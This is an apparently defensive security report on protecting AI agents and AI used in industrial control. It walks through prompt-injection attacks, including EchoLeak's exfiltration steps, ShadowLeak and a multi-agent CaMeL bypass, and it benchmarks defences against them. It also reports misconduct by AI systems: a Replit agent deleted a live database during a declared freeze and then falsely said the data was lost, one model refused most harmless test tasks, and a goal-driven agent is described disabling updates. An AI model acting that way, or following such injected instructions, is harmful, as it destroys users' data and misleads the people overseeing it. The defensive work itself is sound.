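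The wording of a task also affects the risk. AgentDojo is a common test of agents on simulated email, banking and travel jobs. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted its tasks by how much the user had left open. They ran AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, with no defence. The attack succeeded in 43% of cases when the user had specified the action and every detail, and in 64% when the agent had to find some details in outside text. When the outside text determined the action itself, as with "do everything on my to-do list", the figure was 88%, though that group had only 24 cases. The planner's request to "answer this week's quotations" is close to this last kind. Naming the supplier, the part and the maximum price would leave less for an attacker to influence.

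### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack of this kind on a widely used product is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. Its target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers questions from a user's emails, files and chats. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's account:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email worded as a normal business request to a person. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through. The text also asks for answers that do not mention the email.
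2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the confidential details. Microsoft removed ordinary outside links from answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, so the employee doesn't have to click anything.
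5. A browser rule blocks images from unlisted addresses. The attacker therefore routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the list and will fetch any address passed to it. That service delivers the data to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no known exploitation against customers. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its type, which is accurate only if "real-world" includes a demonstration on a live product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a prompt injection sent by email hid inbox data inside a link. The user still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed that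 flaw in July 2024.

Some obvious defences would not have stopped EchoLeak. Copilot already used the employee's access rights, so limiting it to files the employee may read would not have helped. A company firewall that allows Microsoft 365 would have let the traffic through because it was going to Microsoft. The list of permitted image addresses was a sound measure, but one address on it could forward data anywhere.

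In a related demonstration called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a connected Gmail account and send it out. The request came from the provider's servers, so the customer's own network monitoring could miss it. A company that uses a hosted agent has to ask the provider what limits it enforces on outbound traffic.

### Damage without an attacker

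In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform. By his account, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Its messages then said the data could not be restored, but Replit's rollback function recovered it.

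Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced an automatic split between development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Both changes address the fault, which was that Lemkin's freeze was only a sentence in a prompt and the agent's database account could still delete everything.

A badly chosen goal can have a similar effect. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a server's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. A filter for malicious text would not catch either case. Controls that limit what the agent can do help in both, because they apply whatever its reason for acting.

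### Limiting what an agent can do

#### A disposable sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run code and open files without touching the rest of the machine. Many sandboxes are containers, which have their own files and programs but share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the host. A flaw in the kernel can let code escape from one container into the others. A small virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that divides up the hardware. Amazon's open-source Firecracker starts such a machine in a fraction of a second.

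A container is usually enough for an agent that only calls fixed tools written by the company, but an agent that runs code it has generated or downloaded should have a virtual machine. This choice has become more important as models have become better at hacking. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. These voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers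 test models.

The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. If the utility destroys the sandbox after every job, a malicious script that arrives during one job is gone before the next starts. But many agents keep notes between jobs, where an injected instruction can survive. The utility should clear those notes too or treat them as untrusted text.

A sandbox doesn't limit what the agent does through tools outside it. EchoLeak ran no code on the victim's machine, and a perfect sandbox would not have stopped it. It also makes sense to keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox. A gateway can attach the credential after a request leaves, so code in the sandbox has no key to steal.

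#### A separate identity for each agent

If three agents share one service account, the log can't show which of them placed an order, and blocking one means blocking all three. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and listing it in a registry. Systems should refuse any agent or key not in the registry. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when the job is done.

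The document store still has to check the planner's identity as well as the agent's. If A is what the agent may do, U what the user may do and T what this kind of task requires, the store should allow only

A ∩ U ∩ T

that is, actions on all three lists. Checking U fixes the patching agent, because an employee outside the IT group has no right to delete firewall logs. T is the part that would have helped against EchoLeak, since answering a question doesn't require sending anything to an outside address.

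#### Permission at every call

Some systems check an agent's permissions only once, when it starts. If someone later revokes a permission, or an attacker takes over a connected tool, the original approval still applies. The six agencies therefore want a central policy service to approve or deny each request as it arrives.

The service should check the contents of each call as well as its type. At the utility, the rules might let the agent open 20 work orders a day and order parts from approved suppliers for up to €500. Ordinary software enforces these limits outside the model, so a persuasive email can't change them, though it can still lead the agent to place a wrong order within them.

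Strict limits on an agent's tool calls work well when its tasks are narrow. Ma and colleagues tested Progent, a system that allows only the tool calls the user's request justifies. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate of attacks that adapted to the defence from 52% to 8%, and task completion fell only slightly. On a second set of more open-ended tasks, including software and shopping jobs, task completion dropped from 47% to 7% even without an attack. Operators who can't say in advance what an agent should be allowed to do will struggle to write rules that block abuse without also blocking legitimate work.

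#### Listed addresses and a monitored gateway

NIST, NSA and CISA advise limiting an agent's network access to a strict list of addresses where possible and routing the traffic it needs through a monitored gateway. They also advise restricting communication between agents to the intended channels.

Because of EchoLeak's last step, the utility should ask what an attacker could do with each address before adding it to the list. A file-sharing service may host the attacker's account as well as the utility's, so the gateway should allow only the utility's account. Some listed services will fetch or forward any address they receive, and the gateway should block those functions. A web search query can also leak confidential text. An agent that handles control-network drawings therefore shouldn't have open web search, even through a reputable search engine.

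#### Separate test and production data

A coding agent should experiment in a sandbox with its own database, not on the live one. The two databases need different credentials, and the sandbox should have no route to the live system. Test data should be invented or stripped of personal details, since a full copy of customer records in a loosely guarded test system gives attackers another target.

When a change is ready, the agent can submit it as a script. Other software, with its own identity, runs the script on a fresh copy of the database and, after approval, applies it to the live one. The agent should have no access to the backups either, or one bad command could destroy both the data and the means of restoring it. For similar reasons, the six agencies say agents should have no write access to their own logs.

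#### Human approval for actions that cannot be undone

The agencies recommend human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. They also say that the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For outbound traffic, approving each new destination is more practical than approving every connection, which would make many agents useless.

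The approval screen should show the exact command, recipient and amount, taken from the tool call. If it shows the model's summary instead, an injected instruction can make a data theft look like a routine reply. Each approval delays the work, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. The utility can reduce the number of requests by making actions reversible. If it keeps deleted records recoverable for 30 days and holds orders for an hour before sending them, fewer actions need approval beforehand.

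### Keeping untrusted text away from authority

These limits reduce what an agent can do once an attacker has steered it, but the model still reads the attacker's text and chooses the next action in the same step. Several designs are meant to separate reading that text from choosing the action.

#### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, limits an agent to two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If the task needs all three, the agent should not act without supervision, such as human approval.

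The utility's agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, searches internal records and sends orders. The utility could remove one by having the agent draft replies for a planner to send. It could also keep internal records away from the agent that handles outside email.

The rule is easy to apply during a design meeting, and it would have flagged EchoLeak. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. One that reads outside emails and opens work orders has no secrets to leak, but an attacker could make it send repair crews to the wrong pump. Replit's agent could access and change a sensitive system, and it deleted the data without any untrusted input. The rule is useful against data theft by injection, but it should not replace limits on individual actions.

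#### Two models with different rights

In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the actions but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model might give the instructions "extract the price from the email and store it as X" and then "send X to the planner", without reading the email or the value of X.

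CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns this pattern into a working system. Suppose the planner asks the agent to order the seal that a supplier called Northgate has quoted for pump 3. The privileged model writes a short program before it has seen any data:

```
email = find_email(sender="Northgate", topic="pump 3")
quote = quarantined_model(email, fields=["part", "price"])
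send_order(supplier="Northgate", part=quote.part, price=quote.price)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line. If the email contains an instruction to send the drawings somewhere, the quarantined model may try to follow it but can only return a strange value for "part" or "price". The program has no step that sends drawings, and the email can't add one. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity.

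The email can still supply a false price, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. A rule could require the supplier's name to come from the planner or the approved list, and a price from an email to be under €500. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the guarantee also depends on the user's request being trustworthy. If the planner pastes the supplier's whole email into the request, the privileged model reads the attacker's text.

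#### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance. Later tests agree about the attacks but find a higher cost. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided each AgentDojo task among several agents and compared ordinary agents with ones that each ran CaMeL. Ma and colleagues used single agents on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. With no attack present, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

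| Test | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, 97 tasks | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, 97 tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, 97 tasks | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, 57 tasks | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Ma and colleagues, 57 tasks | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% |
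| Ma and colleagues, 57 tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% |

Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused more than half of the harmless tasks. It may have refused them because the test environment resembles an attack. Of the 45 tasks it did not refuse, it completed 91% without CaMeL and 84% with it.

Most failures occur because the privileged model has to write the whole program in advance, but some tasks reveal the next step only once the agent has read something. Weaker models also write poor programs. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that one model often produced a valid program that retrieved the right information but stopped before doing what the user had asked. Such a program blocks the attack but also leaves the task unfinished.

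Policy checks further reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without them, while *Kairos* (2026) switched them on and measured 40% completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both low results may understate what a well-tuned installation can do, because they come from developers of competing defences, and SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test. Peters-Gill's team includes one of CaMeL's original designers, which could bias its results in CaMeL's favour.

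The security gain also depends on the model. In Peters-Gill's test, CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36% to 0.5%. Against GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, so on that test the company would have given up 13 percentage points of completed work for no measured benefit. The researchers warn against relying on that result, because the test used a fixed set of attacks and a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model it tested. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks can overstate a defense's strength. A filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% got through after an automated attacker rewrote them using only a few attempts. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded less than 2% of the time on every model, with or without the rewriting.

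#### Successors in 2026

CaMeL's protection can fail when one CaMeL agent gives a job to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applications, then asked a group of three agents to summarise the applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted data, but then pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

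Their successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any program that mixes them. No attack succeeded against it on any of five models. GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of the tasks with it, down from 73.2% with ordinary CaMeL. The researchers also ran 112 tasks from industrial asset management, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could warn of an overheating compressor. These tasks are closer to the utility's work. GPT-5.5 completed 87.5% of them without CaMeL, 82.1% with it and 79.5% with multi-CaMeL.

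*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a gap in how CaMeL tracks secrets. CaMeL's interpreter updates a variable's label when a step changes the variable. If a secret value causes the program to skip that step, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. An outsider would find this hard to exploit because the privileged model writes the program from trusted text.

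Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used a proof checker to verify that labels follow data through every program written in it. An agent built in this language resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off; turning them on halved CaMeL's score. These tests covered only one group of tasks.

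*Kairos* checks an agent's actions at the boundary between the agent and the systems it acts on. Its developers report that it completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same test, but that 1.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.4% for CaMeL. If outside researchers reproduce these results, many companies would reasonably prefer *Kairos* for work where a single successful attack does limited harm.

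All these results come from agents that call well-defined tools. Agents that click through screens or type commands are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design for agents that operate a screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for everything that might appear. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would click it because the plan included a step for closing such notices.

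*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control based on CaMeL's principle on agents that type commands, and found that attacks succeeded about as often with it as without it. This result applies to the adaptation, not to CaMeL in general. One likely reason is that a command line can do almost anything, so it is hard to predict what an agent will do from its permission to use one.

The utility should therefore give its agent a few specific tools instead of a screen or a command line. If the steps for ordering a part are always the same, a programmer can write them once, as in the three-line example, and use a model only to read the quotation. This provides most of CaMeL's protection without having a model write a new program for each order.

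### Which tasks should an agent do now?

The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026, says organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

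Read strictly, this would rule out many of the ways companies already use agents, and the agencies acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The strict reading is still reasonable for an agent that reads outside text and has broad permissions, because no available defence stops every attack and the strongest ones also prevent a good deal of useful work. Operators can often make a task less risky instead of ruling it out. For example, an agent that prepares parts orders for a clerk to send is much less risky than one that can spend any amount with any supplier.

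The agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy and adding more in stages. For three months, the utility could let the agent read quotations and draft orders, and record how often clerks correct the drafts. If corrections are rare and tests with planted prompt injections cause no harm, the agent could then send orders under €500 to approved suppliers. The control-network drawings should stay with a separate assistant that reads no outside email and can't send anything.

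## How can AI use industrial data without a path back into the plant?

The water utility's maintenance predictor works from copies of pump data, so its link to the plant can be one-way, carrying data only out of the plant. Links are often two-way because that is convenient. For example, if the model's server logs in to the plant's database to fetch new readings, the plant has to accept connections from that server, and an intruder who takes over the server can use them too.

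In their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, or an intermediate server passes it on, so that the AI never has standing access to the plant. The plant should export only the readings or summaries the AI needs. Where data enters a business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfers and "audited staging buffers", which are intermediate stores whose use the operator logs.

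Inbound connections already expose industrial systems to attack, even without AI. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an industry coalition pointed to recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. An AI project that opens a new inbound connection adds another weakness of the same kind.

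### From a pump to a work order

In a push-based design, a warning about pump 3 could come about like this:

1. A vibration sensor on the pump sends readings to the controller that runs it. The AI has no connection to either.
2. The controller passes the readings to the control room's supervisory system, usually called SCADA, and to the historian, the plant's database of measurements.
3. An export program inside the plant copies a fixed list of fields from the historian: pump number, time, vibration, temperature and whether the pump is running.
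4. The program sends the copy over a one-way link to a second historian in the DMZ.
5. The second historian serves as the staging buffer. Software there rejects records with an unexpected format or impossible values, and logs every reader.
6. The model, on the office network, queries the second historian through a read-only account and estimates that a bearing will fail in about 30 days.
7. A planner receives a draft work order. A technician measures the vibration with a handheld meter, and if the fault is real, the repair goes through the plant's ordinary change process.

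The fixed list in step 3 matters because some plant data stays useful to an attacker for years. CISA and ASD's ACSC put network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams in this group. Pressure and temperature readings go out of date quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them much longer. The utility should therefore decide what a vendor may do with the readings before the first export.

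Steps 4 and 5 follow *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued with partner agencies in January 2026. Under this guidance, format checks should preferably accept only known good structures and values. Software should also decode any encoded fields and check their contents.

The predictor works almost as well under this arrangement. The December guidance includes a fictional example in which an operator wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, so it hardly matters if readings arrive a few minutes late. The same example stops data collection from pushing the network above 80% of its bandwidth. Without such a limit, the export program could crowd out the plant's control traffic.

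### How a data diode works

Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built a diode from about $70 of ordinary network parts. It uses two converters that translate between copper cable and optical fibre. A splitter divides the light from the sending converter. One branch goes to the receiver, and the other loops back to the sender, which won't establish a link unless it detects a signal. No fibre leads back from the receiver, and electrical tape covers its transmitter, so even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends cannot send light from the receiver to the sender.

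A plant's diode points outwards, so that nobody outside can alter anything inside. Military networks often point one inwards, so that a secret network can receive data but can't leak it. The plant's diode doesn't keep data secret, because an intruder already in the plant could send files out through it.

A diode breaks most ordinary network software because TCP, the protocol behind most connections, requires replies from the receiver, both to open a connection and to confirm what arrives. The usual way of looking up another machine's hardware address also requires a reply, so Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand for some programs.

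Installations therefore run a program on each side of the one-way link. The program inside the plant accepts the historian's normal TCP connection, confirms receipt itself and repackages the data for the link. The program outside unpacks the data and opens a new connection to the second historian. The confirmation shows only that the first program has the data, so the plant's software will keep recording successful transfers even if the receiving computer is switched off.

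According to the documentation for Cogent DataHub, a product for moving industrial data, nobody can guarantee zero loss over a diode. If the receiver fails and recovers, all data is lost until the sender next refreshes the connection. The utility can number every record so that gaps show up on the receiving side, and have the plant resend the previous day's records every night without waiting for a request. An alarm outside the plant should sound when records stop arriving, because nobody inside will notice.

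A data diode suits a link that carries a copy of the historian's data, but not one where a controller needs a reply. ASD warns that a badly deployed diode can harm operations, for example by dropping handshakes, and tells operators to get expert advice before deploying one.

### Repeating the data

Since the receiver can't ask for a missing packet, the sender has to transmit extra data in advance. The simplest method is to send each packet several times. If the link loses a fraction p of packets and the sender transmits k copies of each, the chance of losing every copy is

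pᵏ

as long as the losses are independent. With 1 packet in 1,000 lost and three copies of each, that is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. A plant that sends 1,000 readings a second, each in its own packet, would lose about one reading every 12 days. Without the extra copies it would lose about 86,400 a day.

This calculation fails when losses come in bursts. Suppose the link still loses 1 packet in 1,000 on average, but drops 30 in a row once every 30,000 packets. If the three copies of each reading are sent back to back, one burst loses all the copies of about nine readings. Those 30,000 packets carry 10,000 readings, so the plant loses about 1 reading in 1,070. That is nearly a million times worse than one in a billion, and barely better than sending each reading once.

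The sender can reduce this risk by spreading the copies out, sending a full batch of 100 packets before repeating it twice. A burst of 30 lost packets can then destroy only one copy of any reading, and the loss rate falls back towards one in a billion if bursts occur independently. A receiver that freezes for a full minute would still lose everything sent in that minute.

Story and den Besten sent terabytes of data through their diode and found that packets were lost in bursts. In their Linux measurements, 99.99% of the lost packets had crossed the fibre safely. The receiving program read them too slowly, so its memory buffer overflowed and several neighbouring packets were lost together. Rare clusters of up to 80 lost packets occurred on both operating systems they tested. Their own program, pydiode, sends each batch of 100 packets twice. At full speed on Linux, 99.62% of 10,000 transfers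 succeeded with one copy. With two copies, all 10,000 succeeded, but each transfer took almost twice as long. Even with no failures in 10,000 transfers, the true failure rate could be up to about 3 in 10,000.

Error-correcting codes use less bandwidth than sending repeated copies. The sender computes repair packets from a block of data, and the receiver can rebuild the block if it gets enough packets of either kind. With an ideal code, adding 20 repair packets to 100 data packets lets the receiver recover from the loss of any 20. This adds 20% to the traffic, while two additional copies would add 200%. The receiver could not rebuild the block if it lost a burst of 30 packets. One open-source program, lidi, failed in 0.7% of transfers with its default of 2% repair data, and became reliable in the tests only at 50%. At that setting, it was the fastest program that completed every transfer.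 UDPcast, which also uses error correction, was slower than pydiode's plain repetition once it had enough repair data to be reliable.

Slowing the sender down can make transfers less reliable. When one test program used a single thread to read packets and write them out, only 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 Mbit/s, compared with over 99% at full speed. Using a separate thread for writing made the slower setting reliable. Anton, Csereoka and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Syslog Message Security and Reliability over Unidirectional Fiber Optics*, found that repeated messages were needed only when the link was congested. The utility should therefore start with a fast receiver and plenty of spare capacity, then repeat messages to cover any remaining losses. It also has to run its own tests, because commercial vendors don't publish reliability figures.

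### Diode, DMZ or firewall?

A firewall's rules are software, so a vulnerability or a mistaken setting can open the path they were meant to close. Story and den Besten note that AI is speeding up the discovery of previously unknown vulnerabilities, which weakens the case for relying on a firewall alone. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) adds that firewalls need regular firmware upgrades, while a diode rarely needs patching. The programs on either side of the diode still need patches.

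NCSC wants every connection to start from inside the plant, so that the plant has no open inbound ports. This firewall rule is easy to apply and worthwhile, but it doesn't make the traffic one-way, because replies come back over the same connection and a compromised server outside can put hostile data in them.

| Control | What enforces the direction | Can outside data enter through it? | Main weakness |
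|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall, outbound connections only | Software rules | Yes, in replies | A flaw or a wrong rule can open it further |
| DMZ between two firewalls | Software rules and intermediate servers | Yes, through a permitted or compromised server | An intruder can work through it in stages |
| Data diode | Hardware | No | No confirmations, and no check on content |
| Cross-domain solution | Hardware and content checks | Yes, in a checked form | Hard to design and maintain |

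A cross-domain solution combines several controls to let specific data pass between networks that don't trust each other. NCSC stresses that a diode ensures only the direction in which data travels. A second diode pointing into the plant would restore a two-way link, and hostile content could then reach whatever software reads it on the plant side.

The diode and the DMZ work well together because the diode keeps the DMZ from reaching the plant, while the DMZ gives office users a place to read the data. NCSC accepts one-way protocols and network rules as the simplest form of one-way flow and suggests hardware for high-threat or high-risk sites. A drinking-water plant is one of those sites. A small factory that can shut down for a day without endangering anyone could reasonably begin with a firewall that allows only outbound connections.

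A diode also protects only the cable it is installed on. Story and den Besten also connected their two test computers with an ordinary network cable to automate the experiments. A plant that left such a cable in place, or let a contractor install a modem, would have an open path around the diode. But according to ASD, a diode may allow some data to keep flowing even while the operator has cut the plant off from other networks in an emergency.

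### When the AI needs more than a copy

#### AI built into a vendor's device

Some industrial devices now include AI that requires an internet connection. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to ask whether the product can run on site, or at least without constant access to the vendor's cloud. The contract should let the operator control when AI features are on, state where the models are hosted, and restrict the vendor's use of plant data. The vendor should also have to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

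The risk depends mostly on whether the device acts on replies from the cloud. A vibration analyser that only uploads readings can sit in its own zone and send them out through the diode. If a pump drive changes its behaviour in response to a reply, the vendor's cloud has become part of the control system, and the utility should switch that feature off or buy another drive.

#### Small models on controllers

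A small model that runs on the controller doesn't need a live connection out of the plant. It can detect an odd vibration pattern within the controller's cycle, and the readings never leave the plant. Updates are the weak point. The model becomes less accurate as pumps wear and crews replace parts, so somebody eventually has to bring in a new one.

A new model file can change a controller's behavior as much as new control logic can, so the utility should treat it the same way. The utility should check the file's signature, test it on a spare controller with simulated sensors, and have an engineer install it during planned maintenance. In its April 2026 guidance on zero trust in OT, CISA recommends multifactor authentication for changes to the firmware or logic of critical systems. It also describes a staging server in the DMZ that downloads updates for security software and passes them into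 the plant, so that the software needs no two-way connection to its vendor. The same arrangement would work for models, provided the server accepts only signed files.

#### Supervision from the cloud

Some operators run SCADA in the cloud. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that adding AI there may introduce new security risks and delay data transmission. A data diode can send plant data to a cloud display, but commands can't travel back through it, so a utility could keep monitoring and analysis in the cloud and issue every command from a local control room.

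This split is harder for an operator with hundreds of unstaffed sites. If commands have to come from outside, they should pass through a broker in the DMZ that checks both the sender and the command. The AI's account should not have permission to issue them. Each site's controllers should also hold a safe state on their own when the connection drops.

#### AI that changes settings

An AI system that adjusts pressure or flow directly has a path into the plant by design. The December guidance advises limiting such active control unless a human is in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Delay is also more harmful in control than in forecasting, because a late correction to a pump may make the pressure swing more.

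The AI's permissions can at least be narrow. CISA's April guidance describes read and write rights for individual data points in a controller. The pump-setting agent could then write one value, the requested pressure, and have no access to alarm thresholds or the controller's program.

### Safe limits that don't depend on the AI

A controller can enforce limits on the requested pressure with a few lines of conventional logic. Let s be the current setting, r the AI's request, L and U the lowest and highest permitted settings, and d the largest change allowed per minute. If s is already within the limits, the next setting is

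min(U, s + d, max(L, s − d, r))

If the pressure setting is 4 bar, with limits of 3 and 5 bar and a maximum change of 0.1 bar a minute, a request for 9 bar raises it only to 4.1 bar in the first minute. An attacker who controls the AI would need ten minutes to reach 5 bar and could go no higher. Operators would have that time to notice and switch to manual control.

The formula would still let an attacker move the setting up and down all day, which wears out valves, so the controller should also limit how often the setting can change direction. The formula also accepts any setting in the permitted range, even one that is wrong for the time of day. A pressure of 5 bar may suit the morning peak but may burst a weak main at 3 a.m., when demand is low. Limits that vary with measured demand would help, as long as the demand reading comes from the plant and not from the AI.

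The controller's limits fail if an attacker changes its program, so a separate safety system must be able to act without the controller. For a pump, this could be a pressure switch wired to the motor's power supply, with its own sensor and no network connection. CISA recommends keeping safety systems separate from control systems. Sharing a network could expose them to malware like Trisis, which targeted safety systems and which CISA lists among malware built to attack OT.

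Operators also need a rule for when to stop using the AI. The December guidance recommends setting thresholds for returning the plant to non-AI systems, such as a drop in the accuracy of the model's output. Conventional software should do this monitoring, because a model that has drifted can't reliably detect its own drift.

### Why not let a language model decide?

CISA and ASD's ACSC cite reliability as the reason language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. A model can invent plausible data, and it may give different answers to the same question because developers usually build some randomness into its output. Its reasoning is also hard to audit, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

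Randomness is the weakest of these reasons, because an operator can often turn it down, though a model that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. The lack of proof is more serious. To show with 95% confidence that a safety function fails less than once in 10,000 demands, an engineer needs about 30,000 representative tests without a failure. Engineers can choose such tests for a pressure switch because it has few inputs and they know how it fails. But a language model accepts any text, so nobody can say which 30,000 tests would be representative, and an attacker will look for cases the tests left out. Engineers would also have to restart the count each time they replaced the model with a newer version.

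Models have improved since December 2025, and a strong one may well diagnose a pump fault better than a tired operator. That supports using one to explain alarms or search the manuals. But evidence about rare failures is still missing, and a pressure switch reacts in a fraction of a second without AI. The agencies' wording leaves a little room for exceptions, but an operator who wants one should have to prove that conventional equipment can't do the job.

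### A bad recommendation can still get in

A one-way link doesn't stop an attacker from influencing the plant through its staff. Suppose an intruder breaks into the DMZ and lowers every copied pressure reading by 10%. The model, working correctly, recommends a higher pump setting. The operator checks a chart of the same altered readings, sees low pressure and enters the new setting. This raises the actual pressure in the pipes, even though the intruder sent nothing back through the link.

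The chart didn't help because it came from the same false copy as the recommendation. Operators should check proposals against live instruments inside the plant. The December guidance suggests training staff to validate AI output with other sensors and even their own senses, which is why the technician in the earlier example takes a handheld meter to pump 3. The recommendation should name the equipment, the proposed change and the readings behind it, so that the operator knows what to check.

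Too many false alarms make this checking less likely. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 weekly pump checks involves a developing fault, and the model catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy pumps. A thousand checks then produce about 0.9 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 12 is real. A utility with 200 pumps would see roughly two alarms a week and a real fault every five weeks. Crews could inspect that many pumps, but they might stop taking the alarms seriously. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare false positives with the rate of true ones, because a figure such as "99% accurate" doesn't show how many of the alarms are false.

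The opposite failure is trusting the model too much. If it has been right for a year, operators may approve its proposals without checking them and forget how to run the pumps on their own. The utility could occasionally add deliberately wrong proposals to a training simulator and record how many the operators catch.

The change process adds a second check, but only if the utility reserves it for changes that need it. CISA's April guidance describes a formal process with engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews, and a full backup immediately before and after any configuration change. No control room could do this every time it adjusts a pump. Operators can accept or reject proposals within the approved limits themselves, but any proposal to change the limits, the alarms or the controller's program goes to the review board, so an attacker who fools one operator still can't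 raise the 5 bar ceiling.

### What the zero-trust guidance changes

A diode at the edge of the plant is only part of the design, because zero trust assumes that an intruder is already inside. Someone may carry malware past the diode on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. CISA tells operators not to buy components that rely on an air gap or segmentation alone for security, because both can give a false sense of isolation.

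The most important change for the utility is to separate the office and plant login systems. If both use the same directory, an intruder who steals an administrator's password from the AI team can try it on the plant's jump host. CISA advises against any direct trust between the two systems and recommends that a plant using Microsoft's Active Directory have its own, completely separate from the office's. The account that reads the DMZ historian should exist only on the office side.

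For control traffic on the plant's own network, CISA generally puts signatures ahead of encryption. A signature lets a controller detect a forged reading or command, and equipment that sends its data unencrypted can keep working if a certificate expires. Encryption is still required where data enters or leaves the control network. Signatures would also help protect the predictor. If the plant signed the readings before sending them out and the signing key never left the plant, the model's server could check the signatures and detect that the intruder in the DMZ had changed the readings, as in the example where they were lowered by 10%.

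## Can an operator disconnect the AI and keep the service running?

If the water utility finds an intruder in the DMZ, it may want to disconnect the plant from the office network, the cloud and its vendors until the intruder is gone. The plant has to keep supplying water in the meantime, so it can't depend on anything it would be disconnected from, including an AI model.

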